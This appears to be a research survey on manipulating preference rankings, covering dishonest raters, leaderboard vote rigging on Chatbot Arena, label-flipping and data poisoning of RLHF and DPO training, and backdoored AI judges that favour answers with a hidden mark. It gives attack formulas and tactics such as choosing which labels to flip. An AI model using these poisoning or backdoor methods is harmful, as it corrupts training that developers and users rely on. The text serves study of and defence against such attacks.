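The false answer may look strange to someone who examines that comparison, since few honest people would prefer item 50 to item 100. A cautious rater can avoid this risk by lying only when the pivot is close to the target. If the pivot is item 97, the lie could look like an ordinary mistake, though it lowers the best item by only three places.

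### What paid raters have done

News reports describe plenty of dishonest work by paid raters, most of it apparently for easy money. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained from Scale AI, which hires people to produce and check training data. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded a project for Google with gibberish, wrong information and text written by ChatGPT. Many still got paid, and some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers.

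Raters' working conditions may encourage carelessness. In a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025), one rater of Google's AI products described pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. A rater under that pressure has a reason to guess, but no particular reason to target item 100.

Raters also hand their work to AI models. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for this. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions are to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." That seems sensible for catching people who use AI all day, but a rater who lies once and otherwise works honestly leaves no such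 pattern.

The documented case closest to a strategic rater is a fourth contractor, who has worked on models for several AI companies. The contractor told Cox that, to sabotage the training, they either choose at random or pick the worst output. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people also rate outputs.

That doubt is reasonable where many raters judge similar pairs and training averages over their answers, but it would be less so in a sort, where a rater might be the only one to answer a question. A rater who did the whole sort alone and always picked the worse item would produce an exactly reversed ranking, as free of contradictions as the true one.

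However, this contractor had no particular target. No news report or study appears to document a paid rater who lied to move one chosen answer, or to favour one feature, in a developer's training data. Such a lie would leave little trace, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

The size of these projects limits what a lone rater can do. According to a document Cox obtained, a project can include more than 10,000 contractors. If 10,000 raters shared the work equally and comparisons were assigned at random, one dishonest rater would lower the best of 100 items by an average of a hundredth of a place. Reaching a 5% share of the work would take 500 people, or perhaps fewer if one person can hold several accounts, which seems possible where banned contractors can return through a VPN.

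Raters may also learn more about a project than its developer intends. Scale AI kept project files and contractor records in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The exposed material described at least ten projects for xAI, including one that used 700 prompts to improve conversation quality. Some Google project files still carried Google's branding. A rater who knows the client and the prompts can decide in advance which answers to favour, even without knowing the order of the comparisons.

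### A rival with a reason to lie

Individual raters may gain little from a targeted lie, but a competing company could gain a great deal. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) models such an attack on platforms that show users several outputs, let them pick a favourite, and train the next model on the favourites. In this scenario, a rival with similar customers first asks its own users to compare the target platform's outputs, to learn what people really like. It then calculates which choices would do the most harm and has malicious users make them on the target's platform.

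The calculation looks for a limited number of label flips that make the following quantity as small as possible:

Cov(e^r, e^r̃) + α × distance(r, r̃)

Here r is the reward that real users assign to an output, and r̃ is the reward that a model would learn from the falsified choices. The first term is a covariance, which is negative when outputs that real users like tend to have a low r̃. The second term penalizes straying too far from genuine preferences, which would make the false choices easier to spot, and α sets how much weight the attacker gives to the risk of detection.

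Wei and Zhang show that if the covariance is positive, repeated training still moves the model towards what users want, despite the false choices. They can't guarantee this if the covariance is negative.

They tested the attack on an image generator with simulated users, who liked airplanes best and cars second best among ten classes of images. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and then trained on 25,000 selected from them. When the attack flipped a carefully chosen 20% of the comparisons, the model ended up producing mostly the classes that users liked least. When the researchers flipped the same share at random, results varied from run to run, but the model still produced a reasonable number of airplanes and cars.

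The attacker may not need the full calculation. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 with one, depending on the method. Flipping the pairs whose rewards differed most lowered it to 5.60, about as much as the more elaborate gradient-based methods did. The same rule would also suit a rater who lies during a sort, because a false answer does the most damage when the two items are far apart in the order.

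The scenario is hypothetical, and corrupting a fifth of all comparisons on a large platform would take many accomplices. The simulated attacker also knows how many of its false choices will enter the training data, which a real one might not. A rival with a narrower aim, such as lowering one answer's rank in a sort, would need only a few lies from a rater assigned to that sort. Getting someone hired may not be difficult. Landymore reports that a former manager at Remotasks, one of the platforms through which Scale AI's contractors worked, said there were no background checks at all.

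## Have rankings built from pairwise votes been manipulated?

Researchers have manipulated several rankings built from pairwise votes, but only in simulations and on copies of real data. The operators of Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for language models, said in a note printed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that they knew of no attempts to manipulate it. The rankings in these experiments all came from fitting scores to many pooled votes on each item rather than from sorting, which dilutes any single false vote.

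### Rewriting the votes afterwards

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, attack two common ways of turning votes into scores. The first, HodgeRank, looks for the scores s that make this total as small as possible:

the sum over all pairs of w_ij × (1 − (s_i − s_j))²

Here w_ij is the number of votes for item i over item j, so each vote pulls the winner towards a score one point above the loser's. With only two items, if 70 people prefer A and 30 prefer B, the best compromise puts A 0.4 points ahead. Flipping one of A's votes reduces the lead to 0.38, and putting B ahead takes 21 flips.

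The second method, spectral ranking, models a random walk from item to item. The more often one item lost to another, the more likely the walk is to step from the first to the second. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run.

The attacker wants to put a chosen item first and may add, delete or flip any number of votes. Against HodgeRank, they begin by rearranging the existing scores so that their favourite has the highest. They then solve this problem:

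minimise ½‖w − w*‖², provided that HodgeRank turns w into the rearranged scores

where w* stands for the real vote counts and w for the falsified ones. In other words, they look for the smallest change to the counts that produces the ranking they want. Against spectral ranking, they decide how much time the walk should spend at each item, work out step probabilities that would lead to this, and choose votes to match. There are two versions of this attack, which differ in how they construct the step probabilities.

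Ma and colleagues prove that if the HodgeRank problem has a solution, an attacker who knows every vote can obtain exactly the scores they want. They also tested attackers who could see only some of the votes, or who knew the final order but not the scores. One dataset held 8,017 judgements of which of two people in photos was older. The other came from an Irish election in 2002, whose ballots the researchers converted into 652,817 comparisons. In each test, the attacker tried to lift one of the next-ranked items to first place:

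| Dataset | HodgeRank | Spectral ranking, first version of the attack | Spectral ranking, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 14 of 15 succeeded | 13 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Election | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The researchers suggest that the failures in the last column could help identify a ranking method that resists attack. That seems optimistic, because the attacker chooses which version to use, and the first version worked in 25 of 27 tests.

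Controlling the whole order was harder than controlling first place. In the HodgeRank tests on photos, agreement between the final ranking and the attacker's target ranged from 0.01 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. About a fifth of the original age judgements were wrong, which may have made the order harder to control.

This attacker is much more powerful than a rater, who can only add false answers of their own. The attacker can change any number of stored votes, but needs access to them, which an employee or an intruder might have.

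### Adding votes during collection

The attacker that Ma and colleagues studied in 2024, who can only add votes during collection, is closer to a rater. They try to minimise the expected value of

χ × S + the number of pairs that the final ranking orders differently from the target

where S is the number of false votes and χ is the cost of each one. A low χ describes an attacker with plenty of accounts and little fear of discovery. After each batch of honest votes, the attacker estimates the current scores, allows for votes they haven't seen, and inserts the comparisons that should bring the ranking closest to their target.

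The attacks used a large number of false votes. The paper gives the number of rounds and the number of insertions per round, which together set an upper limit:

| Dataset | Honest votes | False votes, at most | False share of the total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with ten items | 744 | 375 | 34% |
| Photos | 8,017 | about 4,000 | 33% |
| Election | 652,817 | about 33,000 | 5% |

The real numbers were probably lower, because the attacker skipped any round where they failed to see the new honest votes. That happened 10% of the time with the photos and 20% of the time in the other two tests.

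In all 12 tests on the two real datasets, six against HodgeRank and six against spectral ranking, the attacker moved an item from second, third or fourth place to first. In the election data, the attacker also obtained the exact order they wanted every time. In the simulation, the attacker tried to move the third-best item to the top and make a few smaller changes. HodgeRank nearly always produced the full target order, while spectral ranking put the target item first but misplaced some of the others.

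Voting only for a favourite was less effective. With the same number of false votes, an attacker who did this lifted the second-placed item to first in all four tests on real data, but never the fourth-placed item. In the simulated attack on HodgeRank, the attacker's favourite typically finished second.

A rater who answers every question in a sort can put an item first simply by always voting for it. In a sort of ten items, doing this for the third-best item takes an average of 1.7 lies among about 24 answers.

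### Cheating on a leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by score. It hides the models' names until after the vote, which is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite.

The models' names are not hard to guess from their answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* reports that simple classifiers trained on the words in each answer recognised most of the models tested with more than 95% accuracy. The paper also simulates an attacker who votes only when their own model seems to be one of the two being compared. Lifting one model from second place to first took 696 votes, and lifting another, which already had 47,703 votes, from fifth to first took 3,127. Because any one model rarely comes up, the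 attacker would have had to enter about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

An attacker can raise their model further by also voting in matchups where it doesn't appear. A vote for a weak model over a rival ranked just ahead of the attacker's model lowers the rival's score, so the attacker's model can overtake it without being in the matchup. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. With 20,000 false votes, or about 1.2% of the total, the attacker raised a model by about ten places on average. Voting only on the model's own matchups raised it by four. Even when the model appeared in none of the new matchups, it rose five or six places.

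Those attackers knew which models they were voting on. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 real votes, attackers had to guess which models they were seeing. They still gained about five places on average if they had the past votes, and about three if they had only the published scores.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, ran similar simulations on about 100,000 votes for 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 by more than ten. Fewer than 2,000 false votes were often enough to raise a model two or three places. The easiest models to move were just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores, where a small gain in score brings a large gain in rank.

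They also found ways to cheat without false votes. An attacker can enter prompts that suit their model and then vote honestly. Prompts in Hungarian, for example, lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th. Adding to the ranking up to ten copies of an unrelated model that the attacker's model tends to beat, but its rivals tend to lose to, lifted the attacker's model by up to 15 places. Combining this with well-chosen prompts lifted it by up to 45.

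Both tricks work because a Bradley-Terry fit in effect ranks each model by its average chance of beating the others, which depends on which models those are and what people ask them. Political scientists know this weakness from the Borda count, an election rule that gives candidates points for every rival ranked below them. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, voters and parties in Kiribati have exploited it in real elections by voting tactically and by nominating extra candidates. This is the nearest thing to a documented real-world case, although those voters rank several candidates instead of judging pairs.

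### When two votes decide first place

A few votes can also decide which model leads a leaderboard without any attack. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th.

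Upsets affect scores so much because of how the Bradley-Terry model fits them. Each vote pulls on the scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of that result. If a strong model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, the pull is 0.05 for a win and 0.95 for a loss, or 19 times as much.

Most of the other leaderboards were less fragile, but still depended on few votes:

| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
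|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert human judges, which Huang and colleagues think may explain its stability. It also compares only six models.

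These figures are for the worst possible choice of votes, which the researchers could find only because they had all the data. They are also for a swap between neighbours with nearly equal scores, which a single wrong answer can also cause in a sort. Random noise does less harm. In a case study that Huang and colleagues summarise, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

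### What the operators can do

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* describes work on defences with Chatbot Arena's developers, who were told of the problem in August 2024. The site already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote and looked for malicious users. By January 2025, it was adding logins and tests to tell people from bots. These measures make it more expensive to cast thousands of votes, but don't stop someone from casting a few.

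Checking the votes themselves helped only partly in simulations by Min and colleagues. Suspending users who kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain for attackers who abstained whenever their model was not in the matchup. A filter that discarded surprising results was less effective against attackers who voted on every matchup. At its strictest setting, they still gained six or seven places instead of about ten. Such a filter would also discard honest upsets, and it needs existing scores to identify surprising results, which a developer sorting new answers does not have at the start.

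Fleisig and colleagues found that a leaderboard with twice as many honest votes takes roughly twice as many false votes to manipulate. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, about 50 times as many as their dataset, so gaining two or three places, which took 2,000 false votes in their dataset, would take about 100,000 on LMArena.

They also tested changing the scoring to give less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With this change, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Other researchers have proposed more robust replacements for spectral ranking.

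### How a sort differs

A sort is easier to attack mainly because it may compare each pair only once, leaving no other votes on that pair to outweigh a false one. Min and colleagues needed 20,000 false votes to move a model about ten places among 129. In a sort of 129 items with otherwise correct answers, one lie in the best item's first comparison lowers that item by about 64 places on average.

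The sort does not look more vulnerable than the leaderboard when the attacker gives the same share of the answers. Sorting 129 items takes about 900 answers on average, so a 1.2% share is about 11 answers. If comparisons are assigned to raters at random, a rater with that share who always votes for an item in 92nd place, roughly where the leaderboard models started, raises it on average by 1.2% of the 91 places above it, or about one place. Each lie about other items could add at most one more place. The leaderboard models gained about ten places with the same share, probably in part because their scores were so close together.

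A leaderboard's main protection is therefore the number of votes an attacker has to cast. One person would find it hard to cast 20,000 false votes but could give 11 false answers in a few minutes.

Other features of a sort make it harder to attack. A rater can't add extra votes. False answers about other items also have little effect on the favourite's rank, whereas on a leaderboard they can help the favourite more than votes for it do.

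Adding copies of an item can manipulate a sort only if raters' preferences run in a circle. Suppose raters prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B. If the software sorts only A and B, B comes first. If C is added, it has a one in three chance of being the first pivot, which would put A above it and B below. With ten copies of C, the chance that A finishes above B rises to ten in twelve.

A sort is also harder to repair than a leaderboard. A leaderboard operator who finds a false vote can delete it and fit the scores again. Deleting a lie from a sort leaves some comparisons missing, because the software used the lie to choose later questions. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the lie about items 50 and 95 put item 95 in the lower group, so no rater compared it with any item above the pivot. Without the lie, the data show only that item 95 is better than the 49 other items in that group. Finding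 its place among the remaining 50 would take up to six new comparisons.

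## Does a manipulated ranking change the model trained on it?

A manipulated ranking can change the model trained on it, especially if the rater favours a general feature such as bulleted lists. A lie about a single answer is more likely to be outweighed by the other data. The evidence comes from counting the labels that a lie produces and from studies in which researchers corrupted preference data directly.

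### One lie, dozens of wrong labels

Once 100 answers are ranked, a developer can turn each of the 4,950 pairs into a training label, with the higher-ranked answer as the winner. In the earlier example, where the rater falsely preferred answer 50 to answer 95, 45 of these labels are wrong, and answer 95 is the loser in all of them. It should win 94 of its 99 pairs but wins only 49, about as many as an average answer.

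Random mistakes would not be concentrated like this. If 45 wrong labels fell on random pairs, each answer would appear in about one of them, and the error would be as likely to help that answer as to hurt it.

The developer could instead train only on the pairs that the rater judged. Sorting 100 answers takes 648 judgments on average, so one lie would make 0.15% of the labels wrong instead of 0.9%. But no other label would contradict the false one, and the developer would lose most of the pairs that sorting provides.

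Those extra pairs can be valuable. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, a method for training simulated robots using a rater's comparisons of short clips of their movements. The software places each new clip in a ranked list by binary insertion, grouping clips that the rater calls equally good. After 100 answers, the list holds about 47 clips and yields about 1,100 pairs, and the software starts a new list. Each answer produced 11.33 training pairs on average, compared with about 2.2 for SeqRank, an earlier method that compares each new clip with a previously collected one and builds only partial rankings.

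With 500 answers, robots trained with LiRE succeeded in 75% of attempts on average, compared with 62% for SeqRank. In these tests, a program that knew the true reward gave the answers instead of a rater. Choi and colleagues also reversed each answer with a probability of up to 30%. LiRE's success rates fell less than those of a method trained on independent pairs. In a lever-pulling task, LiRE did better with a 30% chance of reversal than the other method did with no reversals.

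That is a good result for binary insertion, in which later honest answers can spread an error. Random errors move clips up and down, so they probably cancel in part when the reward model learns from several lists. The study did not test deliberate lies, which may not cancel. A LiRE list had about nine groups on average, and placing a new clip in a list that size takes at most four answers. If the best of 47 clips arrives last, a rater who always votes against it can put it at the bottom with three or four lies, making all 46 labels comparing it with other clips wrong.

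### How a flipped label pulls on the model

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes how flipping one preference label affects DPO in a simplified, "log-linear" model. In this model, each answer has a fixed list of numbers ψ that describes it, and training adjusts only a list of weights θ. The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ).

Let v be the difference ψ(winner) − ψ(loser), and let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded winner beating the loser. In each training step, an honest label pulls the weights in the direction v with strength β(1 − p). If someone flips the label, it pulls in the opposite direction with strength βp. The change is

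−βpv − β(1 − p)v = −βv

and p has dropped out. If the model is 90% sure of the true winner, the honest label pulls with a strength of 0.1β and the false one pulls the other way with 0.9β. At 60%, the strengths are 0.4β and 0.6β. The total is always β, so an attacker can calculate the effect of a flip before training begins, and it stays the same throughout.

Training settles where all the pulls cancel. An attacker who wants it to settle at particular weights first calculates G, the total pull that the honest data would exert at those weights. They then look for pairs to flip such that

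the sum of βv over the flipped pairs = G

Finding the smallest such set is a hard combinatorial problem in general. Yang and colleagues propose a fast method that repeatedly flips the pair whose shift lines up best with what remains of G. They also propose a slower method for small datasets that tries to minimise the number of flips.

The researchers tested both methods on human preferences collected from Reddit. In one test with 50 pairs, they chose seven pairs to flip, calculated the combined shift, and gave the methods only that shift. Both methods found the same seven pairs. A model trained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. Choosing the flips first guaranteed that a solution existed, but an attacker with a target of their own might find that no set of flips reaches it.

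They also prove that an attack is easier when the shifts point in similar directions, as they do for the wrong labels from a sort. Suppose every ψ has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. If 45 flips fall on pairs with no answers in common, the combined shift has length √90 × β, or about 9.5β. The shifts from the 45 wrong labels about answer 95 all contain ψ(95), so their combined shift has length about 45.5β, nearly five times as much. Real answers to one prompt resemble each other, so both figures would differ in practice, but the shifts from the wrong labels would still share a direction.

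### Finding the cheapest flips

An attacker who flips preference labels can often get the same reward model with fewer flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito et al., 2025) considers a dishonest rater who can choose the labels but not change the answers. If the reward model's features are fixed, the labels affect its scores only through the sum of ψ(winner) − ψ(loser) over all pairs, where ψ gives an answer's features, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model.

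For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Flipping the first two labels changes the sum in proportion to

(ψ(A) − ψ(B)) + (ψ(B) − ψ(C)) = ψ(A) − ψ(C)

which is exactly what flipping only the third would do. One flip can replace two.

To find such savings in a large dataset, Kusaka and colleagues start from any set of false labels that achieves the attacker's aim. They then solve this problem:

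minimise the total change to the honest labels, provided that the sum stays the same and every label stays between 0 and 1

This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The solution may contain fractions, as if some raters had voted each way, so the method rounds them. Rounding makes the result approximate when each pair has only one rater.

They applied the method to an attack from *RLHFPoison* (2023), which teaches a model to write longer answers. That attack selects pairs in which the shorter answer won, discards those that an honest reward model scores very differently for quality, and flips labels among the rest. Starting from 5% of labels flipped, the linear programme reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% in a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and by 20% to 30% in one of 160,800. In the larger dataset, the attack with fewer flips was also weaker, making one model's answers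 27% longer instead of 55%. The programme did not reduce the number of flips in a small dataset where the models had more features than there were training pairs.

Even the version that needed the fewest flips changed about 5,600 labels in the larger dataset, far more than one rater could change without being noticed. A dataset built from full rankings contains many triples like A, B and C, so someone who can edit the labels after the sort should need fewer flips. A rater taking part in the sort has less choice because they can't pick the pairs.

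### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) is a study of an attacker who adds new pairs and can write answers with any features the attack needs. The researchers prove that the attack can succeed with a number of added pairs that grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset.

Yang and colleagues describe this as the number an attacker needs, and contrast it with label flips, but the proof does not establish that an attacker needs that many. For DPO, the minimum that Nika and colleagues derive shrinks as the dataset grows, and is uninformative if the dataset is large enough. It is still plausible that the number needed grows in proportion to the dataset, since honest pairs keep counteracting the added ones and each added pair has a limited effect on the model.

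The same reasoning applies to flips. The attack on log-linear DPO needs at least |G|/2β of them, and G is a sum over the whole dataset, so doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles this minimum. To change a model's behaviour broadly, an attacker therefore has to corrupt a certain share of the labels, whether by flipping or by adding. Sorting makes this easier for the attacker, because the software adds dozens of wrong labels to a single false answer.

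Researchers have used preference data to plant behaviour in language models since at least 2023, when Rando and Tramèr embedded backdoors this way. Routine tests may miss such attacks. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), injecting pairs into the training data did not reduce the reward models' accuracy on clean pairs.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

A much smaller share can be enough if the attacker wants only one simple feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, began with a public dataset and removed every pair containing lists or bold text, depending on the test. They then added a few pairs in which an answer with the formatting beat the same answer without it. After training reward models on the mixture, they measured how often each model preferred the formatted version of an answer, where 50% would mean no bias:

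| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% was no more than about 100.

When Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models to choose training pairs for DPO, the resulting language models also used more of the favoured formatting. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training strengthened the bias further. One reached about the same level of bias after 20,000 pairs as ordinary DPO did after 60,000. The researchers think this happens because a model can add formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

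These pairs had such a large effect partly because they were the only evidence about formatting in the data. In an ordinary dataset, many honest pairs would also contain lists, so a hundred biased ones would have less effect. But honest raters may not correct the bias. When the researchers kept the formatted answers in the data and added no biased pairs, the reward model preferred lists 92.5% of the time.

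A rater can introduce the same kind of bias through a sort. Suppose 50 of 100 answers contain lists, lists have nothing to do with quality, and the rater always prefers answers with lists. All 50 finish at the top, and about 1,250 of the 4,950 pairwise labels, or 25%, are wrong. The rater lies in about 90 of 648 comparisons, or 14%. If the developer had shown the same rater random pairs, 25% of the labels would also have been wrong, but the rater would have had to lie in 25% of the comparisons. In this case, sorting lets the rater produce the same share of wrong labels with fewer lies, which makes the lies harder to detect.

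*PoisonBench* (2024) also reports effects at low shares, with attacks that make a model mention a chosen name more often when between 0.01% and 5% of the data is poisoned. The logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly linearly with the poisoned share, with no sign of a safe threshold. In one fit, for the name Trump, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the frequency by about 1.8, which implies an increase of only about 6% when 0.1% of the data is poisoned.

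Choosing carefully which labels to flip can also keep the damage narrow. *SAFER* (2025) describes an attack that uses safety-related features inside a reward model to choose them. Flipping between 0.5% and 5% of labels made the model worse at judging safety, but at some of these rates it scored ordinary chat about as well as before.

### Can training resist the false labels?

Some versions of DPO account for noisy labels, but they usually assume the noise is random. One of them, rDPO, assumes that each label is wrong with the same known probability and corrects the loss to match. In *PoisonBench*, rDPO was more vulnerable than other methods to an attack meant to make the model's answers worse.

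In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence against chosen flips in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It builds on their finding that a flip shifts the pull by a fixed amount. The size of that shift, β|v|, is the same whichever answer is labelled the winner, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. The method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

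If an attacker has flipped at most K of the N labels, the average pull during training differs from that of the full honest dataset by no more than

the error from removing honest pairs + K × δ/(N − K)

where δ is the largest shift among the remaining pairs. The guarantee holds wherever the flips are, even if the attacker knows about the defence. Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the trained model can drift. Both results apply to log-linear models whose weights stay within a bounded region during training.

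A guarantee of this kind limits the worst case but doesn't promise an improvement on ordinary DPO. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 pairs and measured how far each trained model was from one trained on honest labels, where 0 means the two behave identically:

| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the pairs with the largest shifts | Flips chosen to reach a target |
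|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty for drift | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. It did worse than no defence against flips chosen to reach a target, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights helped much more. WDPO, which is designed for differences between training data and later use, did best against this attack. The correction in rDPO was by far the best defence against random flips, but it made the damage from chosen flips much worse.

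The 30% share was a deliberate stress test. In smaller tests on three datasets with a 5% share, every version with the penalty ended up further from the honest model than ordinary DPO did. Such a defence could therefore do more harm than the lies when a rater rarely lies.

### Counting answers or counting labels

The guarantee fails if K is smaller than the number of flipped labels, so a developer who trains on full rankings has to count the wrong labels that the software inferred as well as the lies. One lie in a Quicksort of 100 answers can make up to 99 labels wrong, and the guarantee would then not cover a developer who expected one lie and set K to 1.

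With several lies, a safe budget soon becomes impractical. The earlier bound for Quicksort allows for twice the distance between the items in each false comparison. Under that bound, six lies, or about 1% of the answers in a sort, could spoil up to 6 × 2 × 99 = 1,188 labels, or 24% of the list. The true number would usually be much lower, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. Even this bound doesn't apply to binary insertion.

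Training only on judged pairs would make the number of wrong labels equal the number of lies, so six lies would need a K of six, but it would lose the extra pairs that made LiRE effective. A developer could also group the labels by the answers they depend on, and remove or down-weight each group as a whole. Trim-K scores every pair separately, so it can't use the fact that 45 wrong labels came from one lie. No study appears to have tested this grouped version, or compared it with repairing the ranking before training.

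### What dilutes the attack

Most preference datasets cover many prompts, and a lie in one list affects only that list. In a dataset the size of Kusaka and colleagues' larger one, the 45 wrong labels about answer 95 would make up about 0.03% of the total. Long lists produce far more pairs than short ones, so a dishonest rater has more influence in a long list, but a developer can remove this advantage by giving every list the same total weight.

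Some pipelines use little of each ranking. For their DPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt and kept only the best and the worst, as ranked by a reward model. If a developer did this with the sorted list of 100, the lie about answer 95 would not affect the training data, since answers 100 and 1 would still be at the ends. Even dropping answer 100 would only put answer 99 in its place, and the label would still be correct. To put the worst answer first, a rater would need more than eight lies on average.

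Reward models also score an answer by its content, so the 4,851 labels that don't involve answer 95 still affect its score. If it resembles the other good answers, their correct labels pull its score back up. To fit the false labels, the model has to learn a feature that distinguishes answer 95 from those answers, or memorise it.

When a model learns a false preference, its writing may change less than its preferences do. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs taught models to favour the planted answers, but this carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts. This may be because DPO rewards a wider gap in likelihood between two recorded answers, and a model can widen it by making the rejected answer less likely without making the planted one likely.

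A lie about one answer therefore often changes little beyond the ranking. The trained model writes new text and may never reproduce the exact wording of answer 95. The lie matters more if the answer has a feature that few others in the dataset share, such as a recommendation for an obscure product. Then hardly any honest labels contradict the false ones, much as in the format experiment, where only the injected pairs contained lists.

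## What changes when the rater is an AI judge?

Assigning comparisons at random limits the damage one dishonest rater can do, because the average damage to an item's rank depends on that rater's share of the comparisons. If one AI judge answers every comparison, its share is 100%, and random assignment no longer limits the damage. A dishonest human can also only affect the lists they work on, whereas an AI judge that wrongly favours a certain phrase does so in every list where the phrase appears, as does every copy of that judge.

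Asking the same AI judge again rarely helps, because it usually repeats its verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent ordinary user questions twice to five language models from 2026 and got the same verdict 91% to 98% of the time.

The person who gains from a false verdict is usually someone other than the rater. That person may have poisoned the judge's training data, planted misleading text in an answer, or learned which kinds of answers an honest judge favors. These attacks require different kinds of access and affect a sort in different ways.

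### A judge trained to favour a mark

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on data in which 10% of the examples contained a hidden mark, such as an unusual word or a certain style. They wanted the judges to work normally except when an answer contained the mark, which the attacker's own model adds to its answers.

The researchers compared three levels of access. The weakest attacker publishes text that ends up in the training data but can't choose how anyone rates it. A dishonest rater controls the ratings as well. The strongest attacker also decides which examples to alter, for instance by publishing a finished judge for others to download. With an unusual word as the mark, poisoning changed the results on 80 prompts as follows:

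| What the attacker controls | Marked answers that got the top score | Marked answers that beat a rival model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0% → 1% | 19% → 31% |
| Text and ratings | 0% → 25% | 28% → 25% |
| Text, ratings and choice of examples | 0% → 94% | 23% → 95% |

The last column matters most for sorting, and only the strongest attacker did well there. A dishonest rater gained nothing in pairwise comparisons, although a stylistic mark raised the rater's share of top scores from 14% to 85% when the judge scored answers one at a time. The successful pairwise attack also damaged the judge, whose agreement with GPT-4o-mini on unmarked answers fell from 79% to 54%. That is close to chance for a choice between two answers, so ordinary testing would probably have exposed the attack.

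Less visible attacks seem possible. Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training passages for a small model that ranks search results. The model then ranked the marked document first for 97% of queries, up from under 1%, while a standard measure of ranking quality fell only from 0.226 to 0.205. When the judge scored single answers, the strongest attacker got the top score 81% of the time by poisoning only 1% of the data.

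The best defence was to average the judge's weights with those of a second judge built from the same base model. This reduced how often the strongest attacker got a top score from 94% to zero, even though the second judge was poisoned too. Further training on clean data reduced it to 6%, while adding worked examples to the prompt reduced it only to 75%. These figures are for judges that score single answers. Averaging requires access to the weights, which a developer who rents a judge from another company doesn't have.

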